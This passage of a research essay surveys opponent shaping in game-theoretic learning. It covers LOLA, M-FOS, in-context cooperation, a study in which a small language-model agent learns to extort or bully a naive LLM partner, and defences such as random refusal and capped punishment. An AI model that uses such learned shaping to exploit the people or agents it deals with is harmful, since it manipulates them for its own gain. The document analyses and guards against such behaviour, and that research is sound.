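Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learner called LOLA that expects the partner to take a naive step of its own,

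$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of that step. LOLA tries to maximize its payoff after the partner has moved. If the step is small, this payoff is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + \Delta\theta_2\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}.$$

The partner's step depends on $\theta_1$, so LOLA can influence it. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ gives the direction in which LOLA moves:

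$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1} \;+\; \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}.$$

The first term is the naive learner's. In the extra term, $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$ measures how much LOLA gains if the partner's number rises, and the mixed derivative measures how far a change in LOLA's own number pushes the partner that way. (Foerster and colleagues drop one further term, which comes from the effect of $\theta_1$ on $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$.)

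In Littman and Stone's Chicken, this extra term is enough to produce Bully. Let Row yield with probability $x$ and Column with probability $y$, without memory. Row's payoff is $1 + 0.5x + 2.5y - xy$, and Column's is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. A naive Row moves $x$ in the direction $0.5 - y$, while a LOLA Row moves in the direction

$$0.5 - y - \eta\,(2.5 - x).$$

The extra term is always negative, because going straight more often teaches Column to yield. If $\eta$ is above one third, the extra term outweighs the naive term whatever the players do, and Row ends up going straight in every round. A naive Column learns to yield and gets 1.5, while Row gets 3.5. Two LOLA drivers with the same $\eta$ both end up going straight and crash in every round.

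In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA has to remember the previous round to get any cooperation. Without memory, the extra term pushes it further towards defection. With memory, LOLA learns a probability of cooperating after its partner has cooperated. Raising this probability makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner, and LOLA gains when the partner cooperates, so the extra term raises the probability. By the same reasoning, the extra term lowers LOLA's probability of cooperating after its partner has defected. These changes move LOLA towards tit-for-tat.

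Foerster and colleagues tested this with payoffs of −1 each if both players cooperated and −2 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing something like tit-for-tat. A LOLA learner did better than a naive partner, getting −1.28 to the partner's −1.54, but the naive learner still did better than it would have with another naive learner.

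### M-FOS and the partner's whole learning process

LOLA looks only a short way ahead and assumes that its partner is naive, which is wrong when the partner is another LOLA learner. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA learners "arrogant" because they assume they can shape their partners without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats the partner's learning as part of the environment. In the small games, M-FOS takes both players' current strategies as input and chooses its own strategy for the next episode. The partner then updates its strategy by whatever rule it uses, and this repeats 100 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm trains M-FOS to maximize its total payoff over all these episodes. M-FOS can therefore accept a low payoff early on if this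 leads the partner to adopt a strategy that gives M-FOS more later, and it works without being given the partner's learning rule.

Lu and colleagues tried M-FOS on the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and on a harsh version of Chicken. In this version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both yield and −100 if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1.

| Players | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
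|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 each | 0.00 each |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30, −1.52 | 0.94, −0.97 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 each | −85.96 each |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | −0.94, 0.87 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 each | −0.01 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had defected in every round, which would have guaranteed it −2. A partner never does that badly by best-responding to a fixed extortioner. M-FOS achieved this by exploiting how gradually the naive learner changes. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated enough, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection before the learner could adapt.

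Lu and colleagues also paired M-FOS with a partner that could see its next strategy and best-respond at once, so M-FOS could no longer profit from the partner's delay. Without being given the formula, M-FOS learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71, still better than mutual cooperation.

M-FOS's success against LOLA is less robust than it looks in the table, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better result. The genetic algorithm produced the −0.73. With reinforcement learning, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02.

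In Chicken, LOLA started going straight after a single update, as the calculation above suggests. This worked against naive learners, but against another LOLA learner it led to a payoff that corresponds to a crash in about 86% of rounds. LOLA also beat M-FOS, which had to start from a random strategy and ended up giving way. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening strategy too, M-FOS got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5. The player that committed first won, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races.

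### How two extortioners can end up cooperating

M-FOS extorted simpler learners in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated with copies of itself. Lu and colleagues first trained it against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why this order helps.

An agent that can see its partner learn discovers that extortion increases its reward, even if it starts out always defecting. When two such agents meet, each faces an extortioner and can earn more by cooperating more. Both therefore become more cooperative as they train, and in the experiments their extortionate strategies turned into cooperative ones.

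This process requires naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents came to cooperate, whereas a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, no agent could observe that its behaviour changed what others learned, so none had an incentive to stop defecting.

LOLA faces a similar mixture of pressures because it simulates its partner's learning. If it simulates only a few naive learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also an extortioner, and LOLA learns to cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the simulated partner becomes a learner that already yields to extortion. Two LOLA learners that looked 20 steps ahead got low payoffs because each tried to extort the other. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these strategies and trained a new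 naive learner against it, the naive learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms.

### Adapting within a single game

These experiments still divided agents into naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are small neural networks with a memory of the whole game so far. These networks can learn "in context", meaning that they change their behaviour during a game because of what they have seen, without changing their weights.

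Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1. An agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

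Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The second, their own predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict what will happen next in a game. The agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours actions that led to higher simulated rewards. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

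They no longer did so if either the mixed pool or the uncertainty was missing. Agents that never met the random programs fell into mutual defection, as did agents that knew from the start who their partner was. Neither group needed to work out a partner's strategy during play.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify a partner's strategy within a game and move to the best response.
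2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making the frozen agent's best response an unfair kind of cooperation.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

In the second step, the extortioner averaged about 0.9 a round when trained with PPI and about 1.25 when trained with A2C. Only the A2C agent earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation. The PPI agent took the larger share of a smaller total. With these payoffs, when an extortioner averages 1.25, its partner can average at most 0.5. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether the A2C agent was better at exploiting its partner or had a partner that was easier to exploit.

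The third step was also less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute the collapses to unstable training.

Each agent in the mixed pool is a follower within a single game, so other agents can extort it. Over many games, it is also a leader, because its weights change as it learns to exploit the same weakness in others.

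### Games that divide the gains differently

Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperative outcome is obvious and treats both players alike. Extortion pushes agents towards cooperation only if the extortioner rewards its partner for cooperating more. Two such agents can keep rewarding each other until both cooperate.

Bully's pressure works differently in Chicken, where Bully rewards its partner for yielding but never yields in return. If two bullies are both still learning, crashes push both to yield. But once one yields, the other stops crashing and has no reason to change. They could then end up with a lopsided bargain, and which one gets the better side would depend on chance.

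The Chicken results of Lu and colleagues don't show whether two M-FOS agents split the payoffs evenly or one always wins. The agents averaged −0.01, so they almost never crashed. But the average would be 0 both if they always yielded, getting 0 each, and if one always won, getting 1 while the other got −1.

In Battle of the Sexes, shaping can prevent any agreement. Suppose two LOLA learners without memory start by tossing a coin between the concerts. The extra term pushes each towards its own favourite, because the partner will then learn to follow. A naive learner would start to give way once its partner had become insistent enough, but with the payoffs used earlier, two LOLA learners don't give way if $\eta$ is above 2/15. They end up at different concerts and get 0 each, although either could have guaranteed itself 1.2. These learners are much simpler than those of Weis and colleagues,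 but they show that mutual shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues report one encouraging test outside the prisoner's dilemma. In their game, CleanUp-lite, two players collect apples, which grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a river. Either player can leave all the cleaning to the other, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Shapers got naive partners to do more than half of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than when they played with agents trained by the older methods. When two shapers met, they shared the cleaning more evenly than pairs trained by those methods and zapped each other less. But neither player starts with an advantage in this game, so it doesn't show what would happen if their circumstances differed. Stastny and colleagues point out that reasonable standards of fairness can lead to different outcomes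 in an asymmetric bargaining problem.

Another way to avoid mutual extortion is to build shared interests into training. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to update an agent's strategy after each match, using only that agent's own experience and payoffs. The resulting rule, DUOS, ranked first in their tournaments both on average score across all the games, which included Chicken, and on scores in self-play.

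Part of that self-play result comes from DUOS's training. In 40% of training games, DUOS played itself, and both copies received credit for the average of their two payoffs. The paper's version of Chicken gives each player 3 if both yield, and gives 4 and 1 if only one does, so the average is 3 when both yield and 2.5 when only one does. In Battle of the Sexes, both concerts give the same average, so the training would give the copies no reason to prefer either.

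### A language model that bullies another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) was the first paper to test opponent shaping with language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024. A prompt explained the game, and the model replied with a single token, such as "C" for cooperate.

The naive player saw only the result of the last round, and reinforcement learning updated it after every 20-round episode. The shaper, trained with ShapeLLM, also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. This count carried over between episodes, and the shaper was updated only after five episodes, so it could detect how its partner had changed. After training, each pair played 100 games.

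The table gives average payoffs per round. In Chicken, each driver got 2 if both yielded and lost 5 if they crashed. If only one went straight, that driver got 3 and the other got 1.

| Game | Two naive players | Shaper and naive player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
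| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In Chicken, the shaper reached Bully's bargain, getting almost the highest payoff in the game while the naive player got its security level of 1. Two naive players averaged 2 because, in each of the ten runs, one learned to go straight and the other to yield. With a shaper, chance no longer decided which player went straight, because early in training the shaper sharply reduced how often it yielded.

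In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive player did worse than it would have under any extortion that a sensible partner would accept. Each player scored 3 when both cooperated and 1 when both defected, so the naive player could have scored at least 1 by always defecting. It scored 0.10 because it kept cooperating while the shaper defected in nearly every round. The shaper had first reduced its own cooperation, then held it steady for a time to keep the naive player cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. By then the naive player probably defected too rarely to learn that defecting would raise its score.

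Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive players a count of earlier outcomes within the episode. In Chicken, this player averaged 2.60 to its partner's 1.38. But when they changed the partner's action labels from "S" and "G" to "N" and "M", the better-informed player lost every time, scoring 1.00 to its partner's 3.00. The new labels had changed how often the partner went straight at the start of training, so a language model's arbitrary preference for one letter over another could decide which naive player gave way. The shaper won with either set of labels. It also won against partners that initially yielded about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, averaging between 2.95 and 3.00.

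Shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, just as Bully helps both players in the similar game of Assurance by sticking to its action. Two naive players reached the worse equilibrium in 90% of runs, while a shaper led its partner to the better one in every run.

The last row of the table shows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's goals. They raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, above the 4 it could get by defecting alone. The shaper then used its influence to bring about cooperation, and the naive player's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

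These experiments paired one shaper with one naive player, so they don't show whether two language-model shapers would cooperate or crash. The model was also far smaller than those in wide use, and the players couldn't talk or bargain. ShapeLLM exploited a partner whose weights changed between episodes, whereas a deployed model's weights may stay fixed. Weis and colleagues' agent had frozen weights but could still be extorted simply because it adapted during the game, which suggests that fixed weights wouldn't be a complete defence. Language models also adapt in this way, but those experiments used only small networks built for the prisoner's dilemma.

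A shaper that cares about its partner can itself be exploited. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The partner still gains by defecting, and the shaper then prefers to cooperate, because that yields a total of 4 instead of the 2 from mutual defection. In the resulting equilibrium, the partner gets 4 and the shaper's own payoff is 0.

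## Making lopsided demands unprofitable

An agent that cares about its partner's payoff still needs a way to stop the partner from taking advantage of it. The aim is for the partner to earn no more by insisting on a lopsided demand than by accepting a fair outcome, while the defender (the player facing the demand) loses as little as possible.

In Chicken, take mutual yielding as the fair outcome, and suppose the defender yields to an insistent partner with probability $y$. The partner gets 3.5 when the defender yields and 1 in a crash, so insisting earns it no more than the fair payoff of 3 if

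$$3.5\,y + 1\,(1-y) \;\leq\; 3,$$

which means $y \leq 0.8$. At 80%, the defender averages $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$. Giving way every time would bring it 1.5, so discipline costs 0.1 a round. If the partner drops its demand, the defender gets 3, which is 1.5 more than it would get by always yielding. These figures are arithmetic from the payoff table, not experimental results. They imply that refusing one time in five is worthwhile if it has more than about a 6% chance of getting the partner to accept mutual yielding from the start.

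Refusing does the defender little harm in this game because the defender loses only 0.5 in each crash, while the partner loses 2.5. The same calculation gives less encouraging results for other games. The table adds Battle of the Sexes, with taking turns as the fair outcome, and the harsh version of Chicken that Lu and colleagues used, in which each driver loses 100 in a crash.

| Game | What a refusal costs the partner and the defender | Highest rate of giving way | Cost of discipline per round | Chance of success needed |
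|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.5, 0.5 | 80% | 0.10 | 6% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3, 2 | 83% | 0.33 | 40% |
| Harsh Chicken | 101, 99 | 99% | 0.98 | 50% |

In harsh Chicken, the defender has to refuse only one time in a hundred, but each refusal hurts the defender almost as much as it hurts the partner.

### Refusing just often enough

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a rule that leads to the same calculation. Its example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Cooperating throughout gives each a total of 12, and defecting throughout gives each 8. One program will accept only a deal in which it defects once while the other always cooperates, for totals of 14 and 9. By agreeing, the other program would get one point more than it would from mutual defection. Yudkowsky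 argues that it should refuse, because programs that could predict its agreement would never offer it anything better.

The rule lets the defender accept an unfair deal as long as the partner also does worse than at the fair outcome. A deal worth 10 to the defender and 11 to the partner is acceptable, because the partner would have got 12 by being fair. The defender can prepare a list of such deals, each worse for both sides than the one before, and fall back on mutual defection only as a last resort. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it does not treat as exploitation.

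Yudkowsky's 2013 version uses deals that are certain. Refusing at random applies his rule to averages, which helps when the game offers no suitable deal in between. If the partner would get $x$ from its demand, $f$ from the fair outcome and $d$ from a refusal, the defender can accept with a probability of up to

$$\frac{f-d}{x-d}.$$

In a $10 ultimatum game, the responder should therefore accept a demand for $6 at most five times in six, and a demand for $9 at most five times in nine. Either way, the proposer averages no more than the $5 an even split would give.

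People respond in a broadly similar way. According to *Ultimatum Game*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, people almost always accept an offer of $5 and reject lower offers more often the lower they are, and 85% of proposers offer at least $4. This doesn't show that people calculate the probability, or that they refuse exactly as often as the formula requires.

If the defender in Chicken yields exactly 80% of the time, its partner earns 3 whether it insists or not. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that an indifferent partner has no reason to avoid the outcome that is worse for the defender. The defender should therefore refuse a little more often. Yielding 75% of the time leaves an insistent partner with 2.875 and lowers the defender's own payoff by another 0.025 a round.

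### Keeping account of what the partner gained

The 80% figure applies to a partner that either always insists or never does, but in a repeated game the partner can switch. Suppose the defender always yields after a round in which the partner yielded, and yields 80% of the time after a round in which the partner went straight. A partner that alternates gets 3.5 when it goes straight and an average of 2.7 when it yields, or 3.1 overall, which is more than the fair payoff. To make alternating unprofitable too, a defender that remembers only the last round has to lower the 80% to two thirds.

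Crandall's leaders avoid this problem with the running total described earlier, which he calls guilt. If the partner keeps to the target while its guilt $g$ is zero, the guilt stays at zero. In all other cases, the leader updates it after each round to

$$\max(0,\; g + m - v + \delta),$$

where $m$ is the payoff the partner has just received and $v$ is its average payoff at the target. The small penalty $\delta$ is 0.1 when a new offence begins and zero during the punishment.

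In Littman and Stone's Chicken, with mutual yielding as the target, a partner that goes straight gets 3.5 instead of 3. Its guilt rises to 0.6, so the leader goes straight in the next round. The partner then gets at most 1.5, which is low enough to clear its guilt, and the leader yields again. A partner that alternates between going straight and yielding averages 2.5, and one that always goes straight averages 2.25, because it gets 3.5 and 1 in turn. Both averages are below the 3 per round that the partner would get by always yielding.

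Because of the account, the leader also does not punish a partner that has gained nothing from defecting. A learner that defects by accident in Deadlock lowers its own payoff, so its guilt stays at zero and the leader, unlike Godfather, keeps cooperating.

The next table shows what each response earns against a driver who always goes straight and never changes.

| Defender's response | Insistent driver's average | Defender's average |
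|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Yields 80% of the time | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Yields two thirds of the time after the driver goes straight | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Keeps account of guilt | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Godfather | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under every response below the first row, a partner gains no more by insisting steadily than by playing fair, so a harsher response is worth its drawbacks only if it has another benefit, such as stopping partners that alternate or teaching a slow learner faster.

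### Punishment with a cap

Driving straight at another car is a poor punishment on a real road. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for a punishment that is safe and reduces the punisher's own payoff as little as possible. They were concerned that human drivers would learn to push in front of cautious self-driving cars that always give way.

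A Stackelberg punishment is the policy that maximizes the punisher's own payoff while holding the other player to a set limit. If $\pi$ is the punisher's policy, $M(\pi)$ is the other player's best response, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two payoffs, the punisher solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_A(\pi, M(\pi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi, M(\pi)) \leq \theta.$$

Without the cap $\theta$, the solution is an ordinary Stackelberg leader's policy. In Chicken, a cap of 1.5 makes the punisher go straight every time, and a best-responding partner yields. The punisher then receives a payoff of 3.5, and the punishment is identical to Bully. Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff only if the partner resists.

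Cooper and colleagues show how to compute the policy efficiently when players take turns and the possible sequences of moves form a tree. They adapt an algorithm by Letchford and Conitzer that starts from the final positions and works back to the opening. At each position, it records the best payoff the leader can get for each payoff the follower might receive. At the opening, it picks the pair of payoffs that is best for the leader among those at or below the cap. This last step does not increase the order of the running time. In games with chance events or simultaneous moves, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

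To test the idea on people, they built an online game in which two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has the right of way. Participants from the United States each drove one car for 20 rounds, starting closer in half of them, while a program drove the other car. They earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to reach the far side.

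In the control group of 18 people, the program followed the right-of-way rules but backed off the bridge whenever the person drove onto it. With the other 37 people, the program did the same until the person bullied it, either by forcing it off the bridge when it had the right of way or by blocking it until the round ran out. In the next round, the program punished the person by driving onto the bridge and moving so slowly that the person had to wait about 18 seconds and could earn no more than 2 cents. It then crossed and went back to cooperating, unless the person had bullied it again.

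This cap lies between two extremes. With no cap, the car did best by always crossing first, which is bullying. At the other extreme, the harshest punishment was to block the bridge forever. In the simplified game that Cooper and colleagues used for the calculation, a person earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second without further delay. A person therefore gained about 2 cents by bullying and lost at least 8 when punished. On these figures, a cap of 8 cents would have been enough to make bullying unprofitable, and it would have cost the car less, because the car lost a cent for every two seconds it spent blocking. However, a severe penalty is easier to notice, and people had only 20 rounds to learn.

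About 15% of each group never bullied the car. Cooper and colleagues left these people out, since the two programs behave identically until the first offence. That left 16 people in the control group and 31 in the punished group.

| | Control group | Punished group |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once and stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables like this one, gives a probability of 0.0016 for a difference this large arising by chance. Just over half of the punished group bullied again, but most of its members stopped after a few rounds. People in the control group usually kept going once they found out the car would give way.

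The punishment also changed how people judged their own driving, which 32% of the control group called fair, compared with 73% of the punished group. Most people in both groups thought the car had driven fairly (91% of the control group and 85% of the punished group, not a significant difference). People evidently didn't resent a program that blocked the bridge for 18 seconds, at least when they knew what they had done to trigger it.

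The car's horn probably helped people understand why they were being punished. The punishing car honked while someone was bullying it and throughout the round of punishment. Cooper and colleagues report that without the horn, people did not understand why the car was behaving as it did, much as a memoryless Q-learner can't connect Godfather's punishment with its own earlier move. But because of the horn, the experiment can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of being honked at. Comments in the exit survey suggest that the money mattered more. One participant said that anything gained by barging through was lost in the next round.

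The experiment by Cooper and colleagues is good evidence that capped punishment discourages bullying when the stakes are a few cents. They measured how often people bullied the car but not what the car earned, so the experiment doesn't show whether punishing bullies earned the car more than it cost.

### Making every concession pay

A person on the bridge could stop bullying all at once, while an extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma can reduce its demand gradually. An extortioner that learns in small steps will do so only if each small reduction raises its payoff. Against tit-for-tat, a slightly fairer demand does not raise its payoff, because the extortioner gets 1 whether its factor is 5 or 1.1.

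In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) study what they call unbending strategies. Against an unbending player, an extortioner's payoff falls steadily as its extortion factor rises, and the constant $\phi$ in the extortioner's formula has no effect on either player's payoff. An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will therefore lower it to 1, where it behaves like tit-for-tat.

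Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategy, here with a factor of 2, is an example. If Row extorts with factor $\chi$ and Column plays this strategy, both relations have to hold at once:

$$s_{\text{Row}} - 1 = \chi\,(s_{\text{Column}} - 1), \qquad 3 - s_{\text{Column}} = 2\,(3 - s_{\text{Row}}).$$

Solving them gives the third column of this table.

| Row's factor | Payoffs if Column always cooperates (Row, Column) | Payoffs if Column is unbending (Row, Column) |
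|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

A greedy demand is profitable against a partner that always cooperates but unprofitable against the unbending one. When Row demands a factor of 3, Column gives up 0.51 a round by being unbending, and gains 1.09 over full cooperation if Row lowers the factor to 1. Being unbending lowers Column's payoff more here than in Chicken, but Row no longer has to move to a fair demand in one large jump.

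Chen and Fu also consider an adapting partner that isn't limited to extortion. They use the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up a payoff of $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. The partner cooperates with one probability after the unbending player cooperates and another after that player defects, and it changes both in whichever direction raises its own payoff. If the unbending player uses a generous strategy like the one above, the partner always ends up cooperating with certainty after the unbending player cooperates.

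Other unbending strategies work only from some starting points. Suppose $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, and the unbending player always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates half the time after cooperating alone and one time in eight after mutual defection, and always defects after defecting alone. A partner that never cooperates after a defection averages 0.4 if it always defects and 1 if it always returns cooperation. But if it begins by returning cooperation less than a third of the time, each small step towards cooperation lowers its payoff, and it ends up always defecting. Chen and Fu prove that for strategies of this class, returning cooperation gives the partner its highest possible payoff whenever $b/c$ is at least 1.62, the golden ratio, though a partner that learns by small steps may never reach that payoff.

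These results assume a partner that adapts to raise its own payoff. Chen and Fu find that several familiar strategies are unbending, including one produced by machine training, so a player may have this protection even if no one designed it.

### Learning to be fair

An unbending strategy is fixed in advance. McAvoy and colleagues instead designed a rule for a player that is still learning. At each step, the learner considers a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if its own payoff would rise. Their fairness-minded learner adopts it either if the two payoffs would move closer together or if their total would rise, and chooses at random which of these tests to apply. The probability of using the total is

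$$\omega = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\pi_X - \pi_Y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Y$ are the current payoffs and $\sigma$ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a value they used for several games, the learner tries to raise the total 61% of the time when the payoffs differ by 0.1, but only about 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

In Chicken, this rule makes a learner resist a lopsided bargain. If its partner insists on going straight, the learner goes straight more often too. Each crash lowers the learner's payoff by 0.5 and the partner's by 2.5, which narrows the gap between their payoffs. An adapting partner then has a reason to yield more, and once the payoffs are close, the learner goes back to raising the total. McAvoy and colleagues found that two selfish learners often ended with one always yielding and the other always going straight.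 When one of the two was fairness-minded, the most likely outcome was fair and efficient. This outcome was mutual yielding in games where, as in Littman and Stone's version, yielding together gives a higher average payoff than taking turns.

The rule also helped in the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of 100,000 runs. When a selfish learner was paired with a fairness-minded one, most runs ended in mutual cooperation, and the pair could escape even if both started by always defecting. Both tests were necessary, because a learner that optimized only equality ended up with equal but low payoffs, and one that optimized only the total payoff let its partner exploit it.

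The selfish partner never earned less than the fairness-minded learner in these games. But McAvoy and colleagues found that fairness-minded learning could still take over a population, because it earns more against a selfish partner than another selfish learner would. This happens only if players learn for long enough before judging the learning rules. In the donation game, selfish learning won when they judged after fewer than about 20 learning steps, and fairness-minded learning won when they judged after about 60.

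In games like Battle of the Sexes, selfish learning can survive in the long run. Two selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome, with one of them always getting the outcome it prefers. Since chance decides which one that is, selfish learners do as well on average as fair ones would. Evolution based on average payoffs therefore removes inefficient outcomes more reliably than it removes lopsided bargains.

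### Partners that never change

All these designs lose points against a partner that will never adapt. A learner that refuses Bully 20% of the time loses 0.1 points a round forever without changing Bully's behaviour. The fairness-minded learner would end up losing almost 0.5 points a round, because it can only bring its payoff close to Bully's by crashing.

Whether to accept this loss depends on why the partner is insistent. In a discussion of *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, Samin (2024) considers a driver faced with a boulder. If giving way to boulders doesn't affect how many come, the driver should swerve. Bully's moves are as fixed as a boulder's path, but somebody chose to use Bully, presumably because they expected its partners to give way. Refusing to give way can therefore influence the choice to use Bully, even though it can't change Bully's moves.

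However, the benefit may go to others rather than the defender. Suppose a designer chooses between Bully and a fair strategy that gets 3 from everyone, and a share $s$ of the partners refuse Bully with probability $r$ while the rest always yield. Bully then averages $3.5 - 2.5\,s\,r$, so it is less profitable than the fair strategy only if $s \times r$ is more than 0.2. If all partners are willing to refuse, each has to do so just over 20% of the time. If only half are, each of them has to refuse just over 40% of the time and loses about 0.2 a round, while the other half benefit from the deterrent and lose nothing. If fewer than a fifth are willing to refuse, Bully remains more profitable even if they refuse every time.

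A defender can limit its losses by setting a budget. If the total payoff of Crandall's improved algorithms ever falls more than a fixed amount below what their security level would have given them, they play for that level from then on, which in Chicken means yielding. But a patient bully can wait for the budget to run out. A defender willing to lose 10 points could crash for 20 rounds, and the bully would lose 40 points compared with mutual yielding. The bully would recover them in 80 rounds at 3.5 points per round, so the budget deters only a bully that expects the game to end before then.

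### Mistakes and unknown payoffs

Accidents can also trigger punishment. If two Godfathers are both yielding in Chicken and one goes straight by accident, the other punishes it by going straight in the next round. The first then punishes that move, and they alternate until another accident interrupts them. Each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Two leaders that keep track of guilt would fall into the same pattern, because each counts the other's punishment as a new offence.

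Refusing at random makes these echoes die out. If each driver responds to the other going straight by also going straight one time in three, a single slip leads to half a round of punishment on average. Chen and Fu report that unbending strategies of the kinds described here can also cope with mistakes. When each intended move has a small chance of being reversed, cooperation between two such players falls only in proportion to that chance.

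Errors about the partner's payoffs are harder to correct. Suppose the defender believes that winning in Chicken is worth 3.5 to the partner, but it is really worth 4. If the defender yields 80% of the time, a bullying partner would average 3.4 and bullying would be profitable. To prevent this, the defender would need to yield no more than two thirds of the time. The partner also has an incentive to understate what it gains. Yudkowsky adds that the defender has to count the partner's other opportunities. Selling half as many goods at an unfairly low price does not punish a buyer who can get the other half next door on the same terms.

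When in doubt, a defender in Chicken can refuse more often, which lowers its payoff by 0.05 a round for every extra 10 percentage points of refusal. This loss is tolerable in Chicken but not in games where refusal hurts both sides equally.

Crandall measured the effect of such errors in tournaments where eight algorithms played 50 random games with payoffs between 0 and 1. When players' estimates of each other's payoffs had typical errors of 0.15 or 0.30, the average payoffs of Bully and Godfather, which each keep to one demand, fell substantially. S++ lost only a little because it drops demands that fail. A defender that can revise its target is therefore more robust to mistakes about payoffs, though a partner may learn that holding out makes the defender revise.

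### Enforcing unfair terms

The methods in this section work just as well for a player whose demands are unfair. Crandall built his versions of Bully and Godfather from the same leader, and a partner that departs from either one's terms builds up guilt in the same way. The two differ only in how they choose a target. Bully picks the one that gives it the highest payoff, while Godfather picks the one with the highest product of the two players' gains over their security levels.

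Cooper and colleagues' cap is equally neutral, because it limits what the other driver can earn during a punishment, but the programmer decides what counts as an offence. The programmer could make the same car block the bridge after every round in which a person used their own right of way.

Random refusal can also protect an unfair share. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game believes their fair share is $7 of the $10. A proposer who offers an even split would keep $5 instead of the $3 the responder considers fair, so the responder accepts with probability 3/5. The proposer averages $3, which is no more than they would get by offering $7.

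## Agreeing on what counts as fair

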